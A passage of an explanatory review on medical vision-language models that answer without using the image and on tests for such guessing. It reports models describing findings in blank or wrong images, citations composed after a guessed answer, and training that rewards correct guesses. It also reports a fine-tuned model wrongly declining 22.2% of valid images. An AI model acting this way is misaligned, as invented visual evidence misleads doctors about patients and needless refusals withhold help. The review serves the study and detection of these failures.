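Asadi and colleagues' solution, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of each of three benchmarks. But lucky guesses alone would remove many good questions. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Ahmed and colleagues compared their own five models with random guessing. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while random guessing would have given 69.9%. At least one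 was also right on 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which are hard to guess at random.

Cleaning also biases scores on the remaining questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This drop would be expected if the model often gives the same answer with and without the image, because B-Clean removed every question it had answered correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

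The wording of the prompt also matters. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when it was only asked the question. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model uses different strategies in the two cases, though they tested only one model this way. A question-only baseline, such as the one in CLIR-Bench, may therefore be too low if the prompt tells the model to guess.

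#### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way models learn. Training lowers a loss, which is a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They compare the best model that ignores the image with the best model that uses it:

loss without the image − loss with the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, given either the question Q alone or Q and the image V together. A model gains less from reading the image when the question makes the answer more predictable. If the image settles the answer, reading it provides one bit of information per question when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits when the answer to that kind of question is "yes" 95% of the time.

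Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so models never learn to decline them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with blank images, wrong images of the same kind and unrelated images. The original model answered as if the image were valid 44.7% of the time. After further training on valid examples alone, the rate was 96.4%. When the training also included the three kinds of invalid image, with instructions to decline, it was 6.1%.

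Most of the remaining failures were on wrong images of the same kind, with a failure rate of 17.0%, compared with 0% for blank images. A model can recognise a blank image without reading the question, but it has to compare the details to detect that an X-ray belongs to someone else. The training also made the model too cautious, and it declined 22.2% of the valid images. A model that has learned to decline blank images will do well when researchers withhold the input, but it could still guess whenever it receives a real X-ray.

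### Visual claims and unchanged answers

Replacing a patient's image tests whether the model's answer depends on it. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the model InternVL3-38B had to name the structure that a large dark mass on a scan was growing from. It answered "pituitary gland" for the correct image, an unrelated image and a blank one.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) measured how often this happens when a model also claims to see something. They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks, asked each question with the right image, a blank grey image and a random image from the same benchmark, and compared the answers. They counted a visual claim when the model's reasoning described something visible that the question hadn't mentioned, such as an irregular border.

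Zafar and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model. One had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to medical questions, one on text only and the other on images and text. The models made visual claims in 68% to 74% of their responses. In 38% to 43% of all responses, they made such a claim and gave the same answer when shown the random image. Zafar and colleagues call this hallucinated visual reasoning.

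They also report a conditional rate, the share of responses with a visual claim in which the answer stayed the same. It was 60.9% for the version trained with images, and they conclude that its visual claims were more often ungrounded than grounded. This figure is easier to interpret alongside the overall rate of unchanged answers.

| Version | Accuracy | Unchanged, all responses | Unchanged, responses with a visual claim |
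|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 51.8% | 54.5% |
| Trained with text only | 56.2% | 50.0% | 53.4% |
| Trained with images and text | 58.8% | 60.2% | 60.9% |

The two rates differ by only one to three percentage points, so the 60.9% mostly reflects how often this model's answers stayed the same overall. Visual claims did not indicate that an answer depended on the image. They may even slightly suggest the opposite, because the published figures imply that responses without a visual claim stayed the same only about 44%, 39% and 58% of the time. But there were only about 105 to 127 such responses per model, and they may have come from different kinds of question.

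An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, either. When the question is "Is the liver normal?", two patients with normal livers should get the same answer. If the correct answer is "no" for 70% of the patients in a yes-or-no test, a model that is always right will give the same answer for two randomly chosen patients 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is close to the rates in the table. Answers changed most often on PMC-VQA, where questions have four options and two patients are less likely to share the correct one.

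Sometimes the random image can't support any answer, and an unchanged answer is then good evidence of a guess. In one case, Zafar and colleagues replaced an abdominal CT scan with a chest X-ray and asked whether the liver was normal. The version trained with images flagged that a chest X-ray couldn't settle this. The version trained with text also flagged the mismatch, but then described a liver of normal size and shape and gave the same answer as before.

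Comparing versions on the same questions is more informative than either rate alone, because swapping the images changes the correct answer equally often for every version. Training with images and text raised accuracy slightly but reduced the share of answers that changed when the image was swapped, from 48.2% to 39.8%. The advantage of the right image over a random one also fell, from 12.7 to 10.0 percentage points. The model probably became less dependent on the image, though part of the drop in changed answers could be because it became more consistent.

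### Citations composed after the answer

A model that has guessed an answer can still look for something to cite. In Wallat and colleagues' example, a model that can already name the capital of Germany attaches a document that agrees with its answer. In a worse variant, the model cites a document that merely mentions Berlin. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, both citations are post-rationalized, but only the first is correct. Likewise, the model in the lactate example guessed from septic shock and cited a high reading, but a worse model might cite any entry labelled "lactate". A reader who looked up the cited entry would reject the worse model's citation but accept the high reading.

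Wallat and colleagues conjecture that judging whether a citation is faithful requires knowing how the model produced it as well as what it cites. As with MAIRA-2, the writing order alone isn't enough to determine how the model produced the citation.

Training a model to answer correctly may not teach it to use its evidence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested this on systems that search for text. It compared a language model with three search agents that other developers had built from it, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. Two of the agents were no better than the original model, and the third was slightly worse.

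The result concerns text, but the reason for it probably applies to medical images too. A model rewarded for correct answers earns the same reward whether it read the input or guessed. If the hypothetical model at the start of this section were trained this way, 37% of its reward would come from guesses, and training would reinforce whatever habits produced them. A reward that also required the right box would still reinforce guesses that fit typical cases.

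### Signs of a guess

A doctor who doubts an answer might challenge the model to see whether it changes its mind. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested this with one medical model and 60 questions from the Italian state medical examination, using either the real image or a blank one. It found no evidence that the model gave up diagnoses more easily when they were based on a blank image. When the researchers argued for a particular alternative, the model usually adopted it and then kept it. When they expressed doubt without giving a reason, it changed its answer an average of 7.4 times in ten turns, whether or not it had seen the image. Nearly all the changes from one answer to another were for the worse.

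The model mentioned the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions. But it declined to answer only four to six of them at first, and it answered those too when pressed.

#### Looking inside the model

A guess may leave traces in a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes the question and writes its answer. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label from the activations.

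They first needed examples of guesses. Nobody can tell from a response to a real image whether the model used the image, so they ran each question with and without it. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image said it needed one. They left out the cases in between. To stop the probes from just recognising the topic, they rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image with opposite labels.

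On radiology questions from VQA-RAD, where a random classifier would score 50%, simple probes of the models' activations identified the label 75.0% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72.0% for Qwen3-32B-VL. A classifier that used only the words of the responses scored 61.9% and 59.1%, respectively, so the activations contain some information that the words don't. On exam questions from MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis2.5-2B scored 68.0%, hardly better than the 66.7% for the words-only classifier.

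Another probe scored 97.4% and 96.0% on the radiology questions, but these scores overstate how well it works. It used the difference between the model's activations with and without the image, including activations from its written responses. The labels depend on whether the model asks for the missing image, so the probe could succeed by detecting that request.

Even a method that detected these labels perfectly would not detect guesses perfectly. If a patient has an obvious effusion and the question also hints at one, a model may read the image correctly and still give the same answer when the image is removed. Hao and Floresca (2026) similarly object in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* that answers with and without the image can match by chance. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their evidence is correlational.

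They also hypothesize that mirages have two causes. Sometimes the model answers directly from the text, and sometimes it forms something like a false image internally and describes that. If so, removing hints from the questions would help only with the first cause. Testing this hypothesis would require changing the activations and observing the answers.

For each VQA-RAD question, Hao and Floresca measured how much the wording, without the image, raised the probability that MedGemma gave to the correct answer. This measure predicted only moderately well which questions the model would answer correctly and confidently with the image (0.677 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of those correct answers may therefore depend more on the wording than on the image.

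### Withholding a time series

For signals, the fullest set of replacement tests comes from COMMON-TSQA, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for their audit of time-series systems. It isn't specific to medicine. Its 2,600 samples come from fields such as energy, finance and industry as well as healthcare. Chen and colleagues kept each question the same and changed the series in six ways:

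- **Shuffle** puts the values in random order.
- **Flat** replaces every value with the average.
- **Noise** draws random values with the same average and spread.
- **Swap** uses the series from another, comparable sample.
- **Answer-only** removes the series.
- **Zero** sets every value to zero.

The clearest evidence of guessing came from questions about whether a series contained an anomaly. Without the series, three of the four systems always answered "normal" and scored 45.6%, while ChatTS always answered "anomalous" and scored 54.4%. With the original series, the systems scored between 60.7% and 70.9%, only 6 to 16 points better than always answering "anomalous". ChatTS improved from 62.5% to 68.9% when the values were shuffled, so it can't have relied much on their order.

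The input can also change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. On questions about patterns, TimeOmni-VL scored 58.4% with the time series and 58.9% without it, but removing the series changed 48% of its answers. About as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

A changed answer can also be the correct response to a changed series. For example, flattening two series makes their ranges equal, which changes the correct answer to a question about which range is larger. For such questions, Chen and colleagues recalculated the correct answer after each change. When it was different, all four systems gave the new answer more often than the old one. Much of this success came from flat and zero series, where the new answer is easy to find. When the researchers swapped in other real data, the systems gave the new correct answer 45% to 67% of the time and the old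 one 16% to 27% of the time.

The audit that found the data supported only about half of two systems' stated facts also checked their reasoning. The key steps followed from the stated facts in 27.3% of TimeOmni-1's rationales and 34.3% of TimeOmni-VL's. In one rationale, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated that one series had a range of 14 and the other a range of 7.29, then concluded that the second range was larger. Checking only the values would have missed this error. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the audit, and its verdicts on individual facts agreed with a human's 95.8% of the time.

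### Which tests catch which guesses

Withholding the whole input doesn't show whether a model detected a finding or inferred it from something else in the input. A model that infers an effusion from an enlarged heart will lose accuracy without the X-ray, just like a model that detects the fluid, because the heart is withheld too. Only changing the fluid itself distinguishes the two models. The last column of the table covers a model that guesses the diagnosis and then cites the place where such disease usually lies.

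| Test | Guesses it catches | Guesses it misses | Guessed diagnosis, usual place cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Wrong guesses | All correct guesses | Passes whenever the diagnosis is right |
| Region match | Correct guesses with a box in the wrong place | Correct guesses with a box in the right place | Fails only when the disease lies somewhere unusual |
| Value check | Correct guesses with a false value | Guesses that cite a true value the model didn't use, or a typical value that happens to fit | Doesn't apply to boxes; a model that cites a typical ECG interval fails if this patient's is different |
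| Input withheld or replaced | Guesses from the question or from typical cases, as a rate over many cases | Guesses from other signs in the input; guesses by a model that declines only when the input is obviously missing | Exposed if the guess came from the question, missed if it came from elsewhere in the image |
| Evidence edited | Guesses from the question or from other signs, because the answer stays the same | Guesses by a model that reacts to the edit itself | Exposed if it still reports the disease after the lesion is gone; a model that read a second sign of the disease can look the same |

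## Using citations to detect hallucinations

Most of the tests so far measure a model's behaviour over many cases, often against outlines that experts drew. A doctor with one AI-written report has no such outlines and needs to know which findings to doubt. Suppose the report mentions a left pleural effusion, and the model is meant to cite its evidence by drawing a box on the image. The doctor has reason to doubt the finding if the box is missing, lies over the right lung, or lies over the left lung base but contains no fluid.

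A program can detect a missing box or a box on the wrong side without analysing the image. Neither proves the finding is a hallucination, because some true findings have no box and some models confuse left and right. Checking whether the boxed area contains fluid is harder, because a doctor or another model has to examine it.

### Counter-Evidence Verification

One way to automate the check is to hide the evidence for a finding and see whether the model still reports it. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, call their version of this CoEV. It has five steps:

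1. A parser extracts each statement that something is present, such as "left pleural effusion". CoEV doesn't check statements that something is absent.
2. A grounding model receives the image and the statement, and draws a box where the evidence should be.
3. CoEV blacks out the box, and the original model writes its answer or report again from the edited image.
4. If the statement disappears from the new text, CoEV treats it as dependent on the boxed region. If the statement is still there, CoEV treats it as a product of the model's prior.
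5. CoEV combines this result with a judgement of whether the statement is correct.

The check therefore runs from the statement to a region and from that region back to the statement. Because the grounding model produces the box, CoEV tests whether the statement depends on the region where the evidence should be, which may differ from the region the original model would cite.

The two results give four classes:

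| Statement correct? | Disappears after masking? | CoEV's verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grounded | None |
| No | Yes | Hallucination | Rewrite |
| No | No | Hallucination | Rewrite |
| Yes | No | Hallucination | None |

The last row uses "hallucination" more broadly than usual, because a true finding can survive the masking if there is redundant evidence outside the box. CoEV's correction formula sensibly leaves such statements unchanged. In the second row, the model may have mistaken a raised diaphragm for fluid. Hiding the diaphragm makes the statement disappear, so CoEV can catch the error only by judging whether the statement is correct. But the paper doesn't explain how CoEV does this for a new patient, who has no reference report.

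#### Detection and correction results

Zhou and colleagues tested CoEV on four small models with two to eight billion parameters and compared it with three methods that look for uncertainty or inconsistency in a model's answers. GREEN, a language model that compares generated text with reference text, supplied the labels. The figures below are AUROC scores averaged over the four models. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen hallucination receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct statement. Guessing scores 50%.

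| Method | MIMIC-CXR reports | IU-Xray reports | VQA-RAD questions | MIMIC-VQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | 54.8 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 59.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 56.5 | 54.8 | 59.9 | 62.0 |
| VASE | 57.0 | 59.0 | 61.4 | 67.2 |
| CoEV | 60.6 | 59.0 | 67.8 | 74.1 |

CoEV was clearly better than the other methods on questions, but on whole reports every method was close to guessing. In a further test on MIMIC-CXR, 78% of the statements that CoEV flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 50% of all hallucinations. Without the masking step, which hides the evidence, the figures were 75% and 50%. Nearly all of the performance in that test therefore came from judging correctness.

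For yes-or-no questions, CoEV corrects an answer by reversing it. Accuracy rose for all four models on both question sets, by about 13 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for Qwen2-3B on MIMIC-VQA, from 51.8% to 79.0%.

Rewriting reports helped less. The share of reported findings that were hallucinations fell for every model, by 0.6 to 15 points, but remained between 37% and 87%. For InternVL-8B on MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. However, the sentence-level error rate of Lingshu-7B on IU-Xray rose from 1.9% to 10.8%.

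### Visually irrelevant hallucinations

In October 2026, several of the same researchers extended the method to statements that something is absent or normal. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a visually irrelevant hallucination as a statement that can be judged from the image, but that the image contradicts or doesn't adequately support. The definition excludes omissions and statements that nobody could judge from the image alone. A true and visible finding that survives masking therefore no longer counts as a hallucination.

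The CLEAR detector splits the model's text into short phrases and uses MAIRA-2 to draw a box on the image for each one. It blurs the area inside the box, or the whole image if MAIRA-2 returns no box, and has the original model write about the blurred image. Some of the clues CLEAR collects come from the new text, such as how closely any of its phrases resembles the original phrase and whether a "no" was added or removed. Others measure how well the original phrase matches the image before and after the blur, according to a separate image-text model. A small estimator combines the clues into a hallucination risk between 0 and 1.

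CLEAR gave the sentence "There is no evidence of a pleural effusion" a risk of 0.771 for a patient with small effusions on both sides. It gave "There is no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" a risk of 0.250 for another patient, whose reference report ruled out a large effusion and a pneumothorax. This difference is encouraging because sentences that say a finding is absent are hard to check.

Zou and colleagues compared CLEAR with eight other detectors on four models and four datasets. CLEAR's AUROC ranged from 68.4% to 79.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, CLEAR scored 79.8% to VASE's 76.6% for MedGemma-4B, and 75.0% to 65.2% for Lingshu-7B. VASE did better than CLEAR in two of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, both on VQA-RAD.

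The paper's abstract instead highlights an improvement from 85.1% to 90.2% in AUPRC, a measure that combines precision and recall. These figures seem more impressive than they are because a random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of phrases that are hallucinations, and that share was high in these data. On one dataset, a simple confidence measure ranked phrases no better than chance (an AUROC of 49.9%) but still had an AUPRC of 79.6%.

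Two language models labelled the phrases by comparing them with reference answers, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels both models agreed on. This probably removed some of the hardest cases. They also built a cleaner test of 100 pairs of phrases. One phrase in each pair was true, and the other differed in a single detail, such as the side of the body. Two clinicians reviewed the pairs. CLEAR's AUROC was 80.1% on phrases from reports and 82.1% on answers to questions, compared with 76.7% and 79.0% for RadFlag, the better of two competing methods.

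Phrases that describe something as absent or normal made up 79.6% of CLEAR's false alarms and 87.4% of its misses. Reports contain many such phrases, so these shares don't show how much harder the phrases are to check than positive findings. But blurring one region is poorly suited to testing a phrase like "no pneumothorax", because no single region supports it.

The type of damage to the image hardly changed the results. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, blurring, masking and adding noise all gave an AUROC of 79.6% to 79.8%, as did a blur with a quarter of the usual radius. Zou and colleagues treat this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that CLEAR's score depends little on removing the evidence. Blurring an irrelevant part of the image would help distinguish these explanations.

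### Locating the region before answering

CoEV and CLEAR check a model after it has answered. In *Localizing Before Answering*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to find the relevant region first. They also built HEAL-MedVQA, a set of about 67,000 questions on chest X-rays, such as whether the right lower lung has pneumonia. Three radiologists outlined the anatomical regions in the test images.

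The LobA model first writes a sentence that names a region of the image and includes a marker that triggers a segmentation program. The program outlines the region, and LobA gives extra weight to the image patches inside it. LobA then compares the probability of each possible word with and without the extra weight, and favours the words that the extra weight makes more likely.

HEAL-MedVQA has two tests of whether a correct "yes" changes when it should. One replaces the disease or the region named in the question. The other replaces the region in the image with the same region from a patient who doesn't have the disease. The table gives the share of answers that changed to "no" in the image test.

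| Model | MIMIC-CXR | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-Med | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-Med with Prompt Highlighter | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| LobA | 73.4% | 70.1% |

LobA did best, but it still reported the disease in more than a quarter of the edited images. The comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 is unfair because the other models had trained on HEAL-MedVQA's questions. The image test also has no control edit, so some models may have reacted to the pasted patch itself.

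Learning to locate the region helped little on its own. On yes-or-no questions from MIMIC-CXR, the F1 score rose from 0.722 to 0.727, but on open questions it fell from 0.551 to 0.544. When LobA also gave the region extra weight, the scores rose to 0.752 and 0.581, so the gain came mostly from making the model use the region. LobA's task is also easier than finding a lesion, because the question usually names the region to outline.

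### Accepting and rejecting statements

A model can also act as the checker, by receiving an image and a statement and deciding whether they agree. *Med-StepBench*, by Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), tests this on 12,500 PET/CT studies of cancer patients. PET shows where tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, and CT shows the anatomy. The benchmark has just over a million pairs of images and statements, divided into four stages of reading a scan:

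- **Anatomy:** a false statement might place the kidneys in an image of the head and neck.
- **Lesions:** it might report the wrong abnormality, or deny one that is there.
- **Features:** it might change the size of a lesion or its tracer uptake.
- **Diagnosis:** it might name a disease that the scan doesn't support.

These are F1 scores for detecting the false statements in English, without any extra information about the case:

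| Model | Anatomy | Lesions | Features | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| MedM-VL 3D (medical) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Half of the statements about features and diagnosis are false, so a program that rejected every statement would score 0.67 at those stages. The best models scored barely higher than that, and the others scored lower. So a model that can recognise which organs are in view may still be bad at checking whether a lesion has the stated size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may do much better.

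Nguyen and colleagues also attached a written rationale to the statements. When clinicians wrote the rationale, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 30% of the false statements, up from 12% with no rationale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 26%, up from 4%. Rationales written by a language model did not have this effect on either model. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' text was more persuasive because it resembled real reports. However, only about half of the statements that the two models rejected were false, with or without a rationale. If half of all the statements in this test were false, the models could hardly distinguish true statements from false ones even without a rationale.

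### False alarms and misses

Even a fairly good checker can flag more true findings than hallucinations. Suppose a model reports 1,000 findings, of which 100 are hallucinations. A checker that catches 76% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of the true findings will flag 76 hallucinations and 90 true findings, so 54% of the 166 flagged findings are true. The other 24 hallucinations remain among the 834 findings that pass.

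*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for its trained verifiers. When set to accept 90% of supported statements, they also accepted 23.9% of AI-written statements that the patient's report contradicted. Their task was easier than that of CoEV or CLEAR because they compared each statement with a radiologist's report and a cited passage from a reference text. They therefore can't check statements about an X-ray that no radiologist has read.

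A checker that works from the image would probably catch fewer hallucinations. With an AUROC of 80%, about the best that CLEAR achieved on the public datasets, it would catch roughly 46% of them at the same false-alarm rate. This estimate assumes that the risk scores of true and false findings follow bell curves of equal width. The table also shows results for different numbers of hallucinations.

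| Hallucinations per 1,000 findings | Share caught | Hallucinations flagged | True findings flagged | Share of flagged findings that are true | Hallucinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 76% | 38 | 95 | 71% | 12 |
| 100 | 76% | 76 | 90 | 54% | 24 |
| 100 | 46% | 46 | 90 | 66% | 54 |
| 300 | 76% | 228 | 70 | 23% | 72 |

As a model hallucinates less, a larger share of the alarms will be false, even if the checker is as good as before. In the test data of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, the report contradicted about 6% of the statements from Qwen3-VL-32B and 46% of those from MAIRA-2, so an alarm from the same checker would be far more likely to be correct for MAIRA-2. The alarms can still save work, since in the first example a doctor who rechecks 166 findings instead of all 1,000 will see 76 of the 100 hallucinations.

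Missed hallucinations also differ in clinical importance. Four radiologists who reviewed altered reports for *RadMatch* judged 71% of the hallucinated findings clinically insignificant, although the benchmark's developers had meant every inserted error to be significant.

#### Why true findings get flagged and false ones pass

A true finding can look false if its box is poorly placed. If a model placed its boxes as badly as GPT-5.5 did in the test by Chen and colleagues, a rule that flagged every finding whose box had an IoU below 0.5 would flag most of the model's true findings. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited waves that the ECG didn't contain, so checking the citation would have cast doubt on the diagnosis.

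A false finding can go undetected when its box is plausible. A model can invent an effusion and draw a box at the lung base, and a model that will describe an X-ray it never received can easily invent a description of the box's contents. Masking the lung base exposes such a guess if the model still reports the effusion. Masking doesn't expose a misreading, such as a raised diaphragm mistaken for fluid, but a person who examines the box has a better chance of catching it.

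A checker can also ignore the citation. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested language models without special training on statements that agreed with the patient's report but had citations that didn't support them. The models accepted 83.0% of these statements. Some trained verifiers, which had never seen contradicted statements in training, had instead learned to make little use of the report. They passed the usual tests, in which researchers remove or replace the cited text, but accepted 83.0% of the statements that the report contradicted.

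### Doctors as checkers

A 2022 experiment with 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, tested whether highlighted regions help physicians diagnose X-rays. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses.

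| Advice | With boxes | With a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, most physicians made the wrong diagnosis with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. One X-ray showed a collapsed left lung, but the advice was an incorrect diagnosis of pneumonia in the left lower lobe. Only four of the 19 physicians who saw that advice with a box made the correct diagnosis.

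The experiment had no group that received the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes, including those for the wrong advice, and tried to make them realistic. A real model might put a box in an odd place when it is wrong, which would give the doctor a clue.

Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even when no box marks the image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

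Experience made an even bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers examined 20 brain-vessel scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans with false marks unremarkable when the marks were hidden, but only 23.3% when they were shown. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, and the study can't separate the effect of seeing the mark from the effect of knowing that the AI suspected an aneurysm.

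Other studies compared advice with and without a visual explanation, usually a saliency map instead of a stated citation:

- *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with AI and saliency maps than with AI alone. The article argues that the maps helped them distinguish right outputs from wrong ones.
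- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, but only to 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% were changes for the worse.
- In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% when they read the same CT images again with heat maps. This is weak evidence, because they had already seen the images and had no second reading without the maps.

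These studies suggest that a visible citation makes doctors more willing to accept advice, which helps when the advice is right. It can also help them catch errors, as in Senoner and colleagues' experiment, but probably only when the cited region looks wrong to someone who can read the image. When a wrong finding comes with a plausible region, the citation may well make the finding more convincing, especially to inexperienced readers. The 2022 experiment only partly supports this, because boxes led readers to accept wrong advice faster but did not clearly lower their accuracy.

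Doctors can overrule an AI tool. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the tool in 86 cases, and they were right in 76. This count leaves out cases where most of them accepted an error by the tool. In 52 of the 76 cases, the tool had missed a fracture. When a model misses a finding, it gives the doctor no box to check.
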